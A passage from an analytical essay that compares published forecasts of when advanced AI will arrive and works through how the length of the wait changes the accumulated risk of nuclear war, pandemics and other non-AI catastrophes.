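Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and horizons gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for confidence. This agreement deserves less weight than agreement among three independent forecasts would, because the same people chose the settings for all three and the calculations share the same projections of compute and staff. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. Their dates also assume that development goes as fast as technology allows,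 so regulation or a voluntary pause would make arrival later even if every setting were right.

### Asking people and pooling the answers

Surveys and forecasting sites collect people's estimates instead of building a model. Each person gives either the probability of reaching the milestone by certain years or the years by which they think it will reach certain probabilities. The organisers then combine the answers, usually by taking the median. Pooling cancels out errors that differ from person to person but not errors that many people share, and forecasters who have all looked at the same METR chart will share some.

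The definition of the milestone affects the forecast date most, far more than raising algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 6-fold a year does. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116, 69 years later, for full automation of all human occupations, though the two sound like nearly the same achievement. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that answers changed greatly depending on whether respondents were asked for years or for probabilities, which suggests that many had not thought much about the question.

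Pooled forecasts can show the effect of algorithmic progress only if the organisers ask about it separately, because the median, unlike the output of a formula, can't be recalculated with that one input changed.

The other methods also rely on judgement. In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages, and put his 90 percent date at 2085. The shift of about a year and a half is larger than the difference in dates between 3-fold and 10-fold algorithmic progress in the worked example.

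## Are the forecast dates getting closer?

The answer depends on the forecaster. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates roughly one to three years earlier. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median dates for two AGI milestones moved later in the year to July 2026. One of those milestones still got closer, because its date moved only three months later while eleven months passed.

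### What forecasters now expect

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved it to mid-2028 and moved Lifland's by a similar amount. They moved their dates slightly earlier again in August.

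The big revision came on 10 November, five days after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for the same milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027.

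Metaculus lets anyone enter a prediction and publishes the median. In August 2025, the median for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032. The site's July 2026 list of AGI questions gave a median of October 2032. Over the same period, the median for a "weakly general" system, an easier standard to meet, moved from April 2027 to August 2028.

Professional opinion is much more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) made in April and May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

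The largest survey, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), is also the oldest. Its 2,778 respondents answered in October 2023, before the first reasoning models and almost all the evidence that AI speeds up AI research. Both medians were much earlier than in the 2022 survey, but nobody knows what the same researchers would answer today.

| Forecaster | Milestone | When they answered | Central forecast | Condition | Last revision |
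|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Earlier, by about 1 to 3 years |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Earlier |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 | Developer announces it publicly | 16 months later than in August 2025 |
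| Metaculus | First general AI | July 2026 | October 2032 | Developer announces it publicly | 3 months later than in August 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, demanding definition | April–May 2026 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Arrival before 2100 | Unclear |
| AI Impacts | Machines outperform humans at every task | October 2023 | 2047 | Science continues undisrupted | 13 years earlier than in 2022 |
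| AI Impacts | All occupations fully automatable | October 2023 | 2116 | Science continues undisrupted | 48 years earlier than in 2022 |

### Dates and windows

A forecast date can move later while the wait gets shorter, as long as the date moves by less than the time that has passed. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI in 83 months, and in July 2026 they expected it in 75 months. The wait had shrunk by eight months even though the date was three months later. For weakly general AI, the date moved later by more than the time that had passed, so the wait grew from about 20 months to 25.

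The answer also depends on the starting date. A February 2025 copy of Metaculus's general AI question shows a median of April 2030, which was only 62 months away. Since then, the time remaining until the median date has grown by more than a year. Most of the shift to a later date had happened by August 2025, and a March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, already shows September 2032.

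These comparisons are approximate, partly because archived pages can contain old forecasts. A copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* stored in September 2025 lists 1,516 forecasters, fewer than the 1,581 on a copy from December 2024, so the September copy is probably out of date. The general AI question also gained about 240 forecasters between the February and August 2025 copies, and the median may have moved partly because the newcomers were more sceptical.

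A forecast date can slip even when progress isn't slow. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened before. The median wait is always about 6.6 years, so each year without AGI makes the forecast date a year later, even though the forecaster has learned nothing surprising. The date stays the same or moves earlier only if the forecaster expects the yearly chance to rise or sees faster progress than expected.

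In April, Kokotajlo moved his forecast date for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier than the date he had given roughly three months before. The time remaining until the forecast date fell from about four years to just over two.

### Why the medians don't line up

Some of the difference between 2027 and 2050 arises because the forecasts are about different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher needs to be good at AI research but might still be poor at much other office work. Metaculus asks when a general system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so a system that a company uses only internally doesn't count. That could matter a good deal, since The Indian Express reports that the Anthropic models behind METR's finding were unreleased. One person could consistently expect a superhuman researcher in 2027 and a publicly announced general AI some years later.

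According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether that prediction came true.

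Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts, though. Lifland and colleagues think AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks may well arrive before 2028. That standard is at least as demanding as the institute's AGI in ability, though not necessarily in cost. The two groups do disagree by decades, although the panel answered about six months before METR's report.

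The institute's medians are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median panelist gave an 80 percent chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, so the unconditional median is later than 2050. Strictly, the 80 percent is the chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists, so it depends on opinion as well as technology. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raised a related complaint about an earlier question, which asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each scenario. The institute had reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, and it changed the wording after the criticism.

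The AI Futures Project's condition, that nobody deliberately slows development by much, has the opposite effect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 if that condition holds, but also a 25 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. Their unconditional probability is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 percent, which makes the milestone slightly unlikely rather than likely, even though their view of the technology is the same.

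The groups also differ in size and selection. A handful of people who have spent years on the subject write the AI Futures forecasts, while about 1,900 volunteers had answered the Metaculus question by July 2026. People who think AGI is near are more likely to join a project about it, and perhaps to answer a forecasting question about it. A large survey reduces this selection bias but includes many people who have thought about the question only briefly.

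### Why forecasters changed their minds

The first reason Kokotajlo and colleagues gave in April was METR's newer set of time-horizon measurements. In August, Lifland and colleagues had new evidence on research taste, AI's skill at choosing experiments. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers, and Lifland raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves. The model also now allows for the time it takes to train a new system before developers benefit from better software, which slowed the forecast.

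METR's report was the largest single influence on the November revision. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, there had been less than a 4 percent chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implies. After the report, Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations, which mostly put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the model's runs that matched METR's figure, the median was February 2027. They couldn't settle on why the model had been wrong, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

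This draws on the claim that AI is speeding up algorithmic progress, but not on any new measurement of how fast the compute needed for a fixed ability is falling. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so the faster gains in AI ability probably come from better methods and data.

In an older case, a measured rate of algorithmic progress did matter directly. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reviewed Cotra's and Davidson's compute-based forecasts in an essay quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. He found that both were close on spending and the price of computation, but assumed algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year when the real figure was 200 percent. In the previous section's worked example, with compute growing 5-fold a year, assuming 30 percent instead of 200 lengthens the wait from 3.4 years to 4.9.

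The November revisions deserve some caution because many of them have the same cause. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts were saying superintelligent AI might arrive as early as next year, and Mowshowitz describes several people reconsidering their dates in response to METR. If they all changed their forecasts because of one report on one company, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. METR said it would not be surprised by a true speedup anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and a speedup near the bottom of that range would remove much of the case for moving the dates.

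However, METR's report did more than fit a trend to benchmark scores. It also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with non-public data and concluded that Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have updated their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing much the same thing. He says METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026.

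### Track records

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and concluded that all had shortened their estimates in recent years and none seemed especially reliable. The *AI 2027* scenario is unusual because it makes enough dated predictions for its authors to grade.

In February 2026 they estimated that progress was running at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By August their estimate had risen to 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028. The scenario was about right that Chinese companies would trail the best American models by six months, since the gap on the ECI was about seven months. But China had not consolidated its AI projects as predicted, and the leading American companies had weaker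 security than the scenario predicted.

An article in Second Thoughts argued that the February grade was too generous because it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's speedup of research was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted by then. One of the *AI 2027* authors replied that AI companies' revenue, another sign of real-world usefulness, had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. The authors also said that part of the shortfall came from lowering their estimate of how much AI had helped when the scenario began.

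By November, METR's estimate put AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario. That measure had scored worst in February, but nine months later it seemed to be among the best. Research may have sped up abruptly, or nobody may have been measuring the speedup well at either date. In August, Lifland had said he was glad that his 2025 forecast for a superhuman coder was later than his model's. Three months later, his median for a harder milestone was 2027.

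Experts outside the project have underestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute concluded from more recent benchmark results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

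How far such a miss should move an AGI forecast depends on how much more likely the result was if AGI is coming soon. A forecaster who gave a 20 percent chance to AGI by 2035 should move to about 56 percent if the gold-medal result was five times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by then as in a world where it doesn't. If the result was only 1.5 times as likely, the forecaster should move to 27 percent. The miss shows that the forecaster misjudged mathematics, and probably other work with checkable answers. It is much weaker evidence about how hard it will be to automate jobs with vague instructions and slow feedback, which are part of the institute's definition of AGI. The tournament also had 172 questions, so its most surprising result is not a fair sample of its forecasts.

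Optimists have been wrong too. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's late-2024 prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2026. By July 2026, forecasters had pushed the median back by almost two years.

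### The case for later dates

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as its co-authors did. In a post preserved on Longterm Wiki, it quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who, when asked what the bottlenecks were, answered, "Actually making it work." Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, gave similar reasons in January 2026. He said, in remarks relayed by the HotNews.ro article *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, that many people had lengthened their timelines after seeing how uneven AI's performance was, and that real-world inertia would delay complete social change.

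METR's report weakens the first of these arguments more than the second. Anthropic can use a system with uneven abilities productively because its staff know where it fails, and AI research needs few outside permissions. A hospital or a court would adopt the same system more slowly. The forecast dates for automating AI research can therefore move earlier while those for automating occupations stay the same.

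Slowing compute growth is another reason for long tails in the forecasts. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said its model assumes that compute and staff will grow more slowly in later years. If advanced AI doesn't arrive during the present investment boom, each later year adds less effective compute than the one before, so the remaining probability is spread over many years. Money is one constraint, because a company whose revenue growth slows can't keep increasing its spending on chips at the old rate for long. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but in August Lifland and colleagues used a median estimate of 5- to 7-fold for current growth because they expected it to slow soon.

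Even forecasters who expect fast progress allow for unknown obstacles. In August Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures authors, thought the model's 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high and put it at 60 percent. He suggested that once AI systems had enough technical skill, their unreliable judgement and imperfect alignment might become the bottleneck. Mowshowitz, writing after the METR report, still put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 slightly below half, though he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, none had arrived by the end of 2028.

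Laboratories might also choose to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. The AI Futures Project had gone further in July, proposing an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* reported. A pause of a few weeks at one company would hardly change any of the dates in the table. The project's own 2027 forecast assumes there is no such international agreement, so it would no longer apply if one were made.

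## What does a shorter wait do to total risk if the yearly risk is constant?

Suppose that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and all other catastrophes that could happen before advanced AI arrives have a combined hazard rate λ that is the same every year. A shorter wait then always lowers the chance of a catastrophe before the AI arrives, leaving aside the one-time risk from the AI itself.

With a constant rate, the cumulative hazard over a window of T years is H = λT. The chances of surviving each short piece of the window multiply to e^(−λT), so the probability of catastrophe before arrival is

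P = 1 − e^(−λT)

At a constant risk of 0.2 percent a year, a 30-year wait has a cumulative hazard of 0.06, which gives a 5.8 percent chance of catastrophe. Shortening the wait to 10 years lowers the cumulative hazard to 0.02 and the chance of catastrophe to 2.0 percent, a reduction of 3.8 percentage points.

If the yearly risk is constant, surviving fifty years makes the next year neither safer nor more dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that the exponential curve is the only survival curve with this property. Radioactive decay follows the same curve, which is why it has a half-life. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which applies the model to AI agents failing at long tasks, explains that the half-life is the median time remaining from any starting point. At a risk of 0.2 percent a year, the half-life is about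 347 years.

Multiplying the yearly rate by the number of years gives nearly the right answer while the product is small. For the 30-year wait at 0.2 percent a year, it gives 6 percent instead of 5.8. For 20 years at 1 percent, it gives 20 percent instead of 18.1. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* describes a passenger who takes 100 flights, each with a 1-in-100 chance of a long delay. Multiplying gives 100 percent, but the true chance of at least one long delay is 63 percent. When the product is 0.1, multiplying overstates the risk by about 5 percent. The product reaches 0.1 after 50 years at 0.2 percent a year, but after only 10 years at 1 percent.

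Few plausible changes in the rate of algorithmic progress shorten the wait by 20 years. In the earlier example of a milestone needing 10,000 times today's effective compute, 3-fold algorithmic progress a year cut the wait from 5.7 years to 3.4. If the risk is 0.2 percent a year, that lowers the total risk before arrival from 1.1 percent to 0.7 percent. Going from 3-fold to 6-fold progress shortens the wait by another eight months and lowers the risk by another 0.13 percentage points.

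### If the hazard continues after arrival

All of this assumes, as McAleese does, that the hazard drops to zero when advanced AI arrives. A system less capable or less trusted than McAleese's superintelligence might leave the other dangers in place, and advanced AI could add lasting dangers, such as new weapons.

Let λ₀ be the yearly hazard before arrival and λ₁ the yearly hazard afterwards. Over a fixed period of Y years, the cumulative hazard is

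H = λ₀ × T + λ₁ × (Y − T)

If AI arrives ΔT years sooner, the total hazard changes by (λ₁ − λ₀) × ΔT, because those years now have the yearly hazard after arrival, λ₁, instead of the one before, λ₀. If the hazard is 0.2 percent a year before arrival and 0.5 percent after, arriving 20 years sooner adds 0.003 × 20 = 0.06, as much as the original 30-year wait contributed (0.002 × 30).

The table shows the total risk over the 74 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100, with a hazard of 0.2 percent a year before arrival:

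| Yearly hazard after arrival | Risk by 2100 if the wait is 30 years | Risk by 2100 if the wait is 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.05% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.2% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.5% | 24.4% | 28.8% |

In every row, the risk before arrival is 5.8 percent for the longer wait and 2.0 percent for the shorter one. In the last row, an earlier arrival reduces the risk before arrival but increases the risk by 2100. Saying that faster AI makes the world safer or more dangerous is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which of these risks is meant.

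The effect on total risk also depends on the end date. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents an economic model of technology and survival in which a sudden jump in technology removes a slice from the curve of hazard over time. That is the only effect if there is no end date. If the count stops at 2100, however, some hazard that would have come after 2100 now falls before it and must be subtracted from the reduction.

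Shortening the wait for AI improves humanity's odds in the very long run only if the yearly risk, summed over all future years, is finite. If the yearly risk stays above some fixed positive level forever, a catastrophe is certain eventually, no matter when AI arrives. Even at 0.05 percent a year, the chance of having avoided one falls to half in about 1,400 years. A constant yearly risk is a reasonable model for a few decades, but anyone who expects humanity to last has to assume that the risk falls at some point.

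### An uncertain arrival date

Forecasters don't know how long the wait will be, so the risk before arrival is an average over possible dates. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year and the wait is equally likely to be 5 or 35 years. The risk is 4.9 percent for the short wait and 29.5 percent for the long one, which averages 17.2 percent. If the wait were known to be 20 years, the mean of the two, the risk would be 18.1 percent.

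Using the mean date overstates the risk because later years add less to it than earlier ones. Lengthening the wait from 5 to 20 years adds 13.2 percentage points, but lengthening it from 20 to 35 adds only 11.4, since a catastrophe is more likely to have happened already. The 35-year wait therefore raises the average by less than the 5-year wait lowers it. The error is small when the hazard is low. At 0.2 percent a year, averaging the risks for the 5- and 35-year waits gives 3.88 percent, while using the 20-year mean gives 3.92 percent.

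Using the median date, which forecasters usually quote, can understate the risk by more than the mean date overstates it. The forecaster from the previous section thinks AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given year. The median wait is then 6.6 years, but the mean is about 9.5 because some possible waits are very long. With a background hazard of 1 percent a year, the risk before arrival is 8.7 percent. Using the mean date gives 9.1 percent, while using the median date gives only 6.4 percent.

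Many real timelines have long tails like this one. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for an automated coder had a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085, which implies a one in ten chance of waiting about 60 years or more. If a forecaster also thinks AI may never arrive, the mean date doesn't exist. The forecaster then has to choose an end date, such as 2100, and average the risk over every possible arrival date up to that year and the case in which AI hasn't arrived by then.

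### An uncertain rate

The yearly risk is at least as uncertain as the date. Someone in 1945 might have thought the yearly chance of nuclear war was fixed at either 0.1 percent or 1 percent, with equal odds, for an average estimate of 0.55 percent. The chance of going eighty years without a nuclear war is 92 percent at the lower rate and 45 percent at the higher one. After eighty years without one, they should put the probability of the higher rate at 33 percent, which lowers their average estimate to 0.39 percent.

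The true rate stayed constant in this example, but the estimate fell because long survival is evidence of a low rate. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) reports the general result from research on lifetimes that if a population contains groups with different constant failure rates, its overall failure rate falls with time, because members of the high-rate groups tend to fail earlier.

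Averaging the rates before calculating the risk therefore overstates it, just as averaging the dates does. For someone who gives the two rates equal odds, the risk over the next 30 years is 14.4 percent. Using the average rate of 0.55 percent instead gives 15.2 percent.

The survival record can rule out some high estimates. A 2013 analysis put the yearly probability of nuclear war anywhere from 0.0001 to 7 percent. *Time to nuclear Armageddon* points out that at a constant 7 percent, the chance of a war within 70 years would have been 99 percent. The record is much less useful for judging the lower figures, since 70 years without a nuclear war would be unsurprising at either 0.1 or 0.0001 percent.

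A record of survival also provides little evidence about new dangers. Cheap tools for designing pathogens are new, so decades without an engineered pandemic can't show that the present risk is low. Extinction would also leave nobody to record it, so anyone able to ask about the risk would find an unbroken record of survival, whether the risk had been high or low. Philosophers disagree about how much such a record should count.

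### Ord's estimates of non-AI risk

The best-known set of estimates is in the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord estimates the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. His definition is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. His figures are:

- 1 in 10,000 for all natural disasters together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes
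- 1 in 10,000 for naturally arising pandemics
- 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage
- 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics
- 1 in 30 for human-made risks that nobody has foreseen
- 1 in 50 for other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology
- 1 in 10 for AI that doesn't share human aims

The figure for natural disasters is the best supported, because humans and other mammals have a very long record of surviving them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite research that uses this record to put the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000, which is compatible with Ord's estimate of about 1 in a million.

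McAleese adds the natural risks to those from natural pandemics, nuclear war and environmental damage, and gets a total state risk of about 0.003 percent a year. At that rate, moving the arrival date by 20 years barely changes the total risk. McAleese concludes that humanity could wait 1,000 years for superintelligence without accumulating much state risk. Using the formula, the accumulated risk over that period is about 3 percent.

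This low total depends on treating engineered pandemics and the other new technologies as step risks. But once people know how to make a dangerous pathogen, someone could release it in any year, as with a state risk. If all of Ord's non-AI risks build up year by year, the rate is about 0.09 percent a year, nearly 30 times as high. How we classify these technologies therefore affects the total far more than any dispute over asteroids or nuclear war.

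Converting Ord's figures to yearly rates raises a further problem. Dividing a hundred-year risk by 100 assumes that the risk lasts all century, while the simple formula assumes that it ends when AI arrives. Suppose a forecaster puts the non-AI risk for the century at about 9 percent and also expects AI to end that risk in 30 years. The whole 9 percent must then fall within those 30 years, so the yearly rate is about 0.3 percent instead of 0.09 percent. Forecasters rarely say in their published estimates what they assume about AI's effect on the other risks.

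Ord warns that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird thought even this range was surprisingly confident and that the uncertainty about some risks might span orders of magnitude. Ord has also changed his mind about some of the trends. *The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024) describes climate risk as falling and nuclear risk as higher since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

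The rate of 0.2 percent a year in the examples above is close to two published figures, but neither measures non-AI risk. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, derives 0.2 percent from a version of the doomsday argument, a highly controversial attempt to infer humanity's future from the number of people who have lived so far. In Aird's 2020 database of estimates, Ord's overall risk of 1 in 6 per century is about 0.19 percent a year, but more than half of that is from AI. Other totals in the database range from 0.01 to 0.71 percent a year. Many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers, so agreement among them is weak evidence.

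### Nuclear war and forecasting tournaments

Estimates for nuclear war look much higher, mostly because they include smaller events. A table from 80,000 Hours lists yearly estimates of 0.28 to 2.21 percent for events ranging from a single hostile detonation to a war that kills a million people. The highest comes from a 2005 survey in which security experts gave a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but that hardly shows the estimate was wrong, since it implied an 80 percent chance of no attack.

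Estimates for war between the largest nuclear powers are lower. Rethink Priorities put the yearly chance of any nuclear war at about 1.1 percent and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38 percent. Professional forecasters in Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* gave a 0.35 percent chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of specialists, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert gave 5 percent, about 0.25 percent a year, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent, about 0.05 percent a year. A sample of the American public gave 10 percent.

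Even a war on that scale would probably not end humanity. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20 to 50 percent, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at about 0.01 percent, a tenth of Ord's figure. Scouras (2019) says in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that nuclear war isn't an existential risk at all. On 80,000 Hours' figures, treating a 1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war as a yearly chance of extinction would therefore exaggerate the benefit of a shorter wait several thousandfold. Estimates of the chance of war are also weak, because they rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty, according to Scouras.

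Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave separate estimates for human extinction and for catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The superforecasters gave 9 percent and 1 percent.

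These totals include AI risk, which explains most of the disagreement about catastrophe. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent and the superforecasters at about 2 percent. Subtracting the AI risk leaves about 0.12 percent a year for the experts and 0.09 percent for the superforecasters. These figures are rough, because medians from separate questions don't have to add up, but the two groups seem much closer on the other dangers than on AI.

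The table applies these rates to a wait of 10 years instead of 30, assuming that the hazard is constant and ends completely at arrival:

| Event | Source of estimate | Yearly rate | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, state risks only | McAleese, from Ord's figures | 0.003% | 0.06 points |
| Existential catastrophe, all non-AI causes | Ord's figures combined | 0.09% | 1.8 points |
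| Death of a tenth of humanity, non-AI causes | 2022 tournament | 0.09–0.12% | 1.8–2.3 points |
| Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people | Williams and colleagues | 0.05–0.25% | 1.0–4.8 points |
| Nuclear attack or war of any size | 80,000 Hours | 0.28–2.2% | 5–29 points |

Estimates this rough can still be useful. Martin Hellman, writing about the failure of nuclear deterrence, argues that knowing a risk to within one or two orders of magnitude is often enough to make a decision. If the concern is existential catastrophe and Ord is roughly right, even getting advanced AI 20 years sooner reduces the risk accumulated during the wait by less than 2 percentage points. The reduction might be much larger for someone who cares about any nuclear war, but only if advanced AI would reliably prevent one.

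If the yearly risk is constant, halving it reduces total risk exactly as much as halving the wait, and it takes no time away from safety research. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that six policies together, including a crisis hotline among all nuclear-armed states, would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. That would reduce nuclear risk as much as bringing AI forward from 30 years away to 15. However, the same experts gave the hotline only a 15 percent chance of going ahead.

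## What changes if the yearly risk varies with time, technology or speed?

Suppose the hazard rate rises evenly from 0.1 percent a year now to 1.9 percent a year when advanced AI arrives in 20 years, and that arrival ends the danger. The average rate is 1 percent, so the cumulative hazard, H, is 0.20 and the probability of catastrophe before arrival is 18.1 percent. Now suppose better algorithms halve the wait. The new total depends on why the hazard was rising:

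| What the hazard depends on | H over 10 years | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.055 | 5.4% |
| The level of technology | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| A fixed risk for each step of progress | 0.20 | 18.1% |
| The square of the speed of progress | 0.40 | 33.0% |

The yearly risk might rise with the date, for example because of a worsening dispute between two nuclear powers that would develop the same way whatever happened in AI. If AI arrives after 10 years, the yearly risk has only reached 1 percent, and the world avoids the higher risk of the second decade.

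If the hazard depends on technology, it still rises to 1.9 percent, but in half the time. It spends half as long at each level, so H halves. The risk that someone releases an engineered pathogen is an example, if that risk grows as the tools for making one improve.

A fixed risk per step could come from switching on each more capable AI system for the first time. If developers take the same steps in 10 years instead of 20, the yearly hazard doubles and the total hazard H stays the same. In the last row, hurrying makes each step more dangerous, perhaps because developers test less. At twice the speed, the yearly hazard is four times as high for half as many years, which doubles H.

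Whether the yearly risk rises or falls over time affects the total risk only if the yearly risk depends on the date. If it fell from 1.9 to 0.1 percent over the 20 years instead of rising, a 10-year wait would carry a total risk of 13.5 percent instead of 5.4 percent, because an early arrival would remove the last and safest years. If the yearly risk depends on technology, the total is 9.5 percent in both cases.

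### From time to technology level

These results follow from adding up the hazard over levels of technology instead of over years. Let A be the level of technology and v the speed of progress, in levels per year. Getting through a small step dA takes dA/v years. With a hazard rate of λ, that step adds λ × dA/v to the total, so

H = ∫ (λ/v) dA

where the integral adds up the steps from today's level to the level at arrival.

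With state risk, λ depends only on A, so doubling v halves every term because the world spends half as long at each level. If λ is proportional to v, the speed cancels out, which is why a fixed risk per step gives the same total at any speed. More generally, if λ is some function of A multiplied by v^ζ, doubling the speed multiplies H by 2^(ζ−1), so faster progress adds risk when ζ is above 1. The exponent ζ is 0 for pure state risk, 1 for a fixed risk per step and 2 in the last row of the table.

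A hazard that depends on the date doesn't fit this formula, because the level of technology alone doesn't determine it.

The formula also assumes that progress continues through the dangerous levels. Suppose AI climbs to the 1.9 percent level in 10 years and then stalls there for another 10, so that advanced AI arrives in year 20 as before. H is then 0.29 (0.10 from the climb and 0.19 from the stall), which raises the probability of catastrophe from 18.1 to 25.2 percent. This could happen if a burst of algorithmic progress were followed by a slowdown in compute before AI reached the milestone.

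### Why richer societies might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this change of variables in *Existential Risk and Growth* to argue that faster technological progress usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run. Their December 2024 draft starts with a hazard that depends only on the level of technology. If that hazard falls towards zero fast enough as technology advances, faster progress gets humanity to safe levels sooner and lowers the accumulated risk. Otherwise a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of progress.

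A permanent increase in speed can even make survival possible where it was impossible before. Suppose the hazard is proportional to 1/A, where A is the level of technology. If technology grows linearly with time, the hazard falls like 1/t and its sum over all future years is infinite, so the chance of surviving forever is zero. If technology grows with the square of time, the hazard falls like 1/t² and the sum is finite, so that chance is positive.

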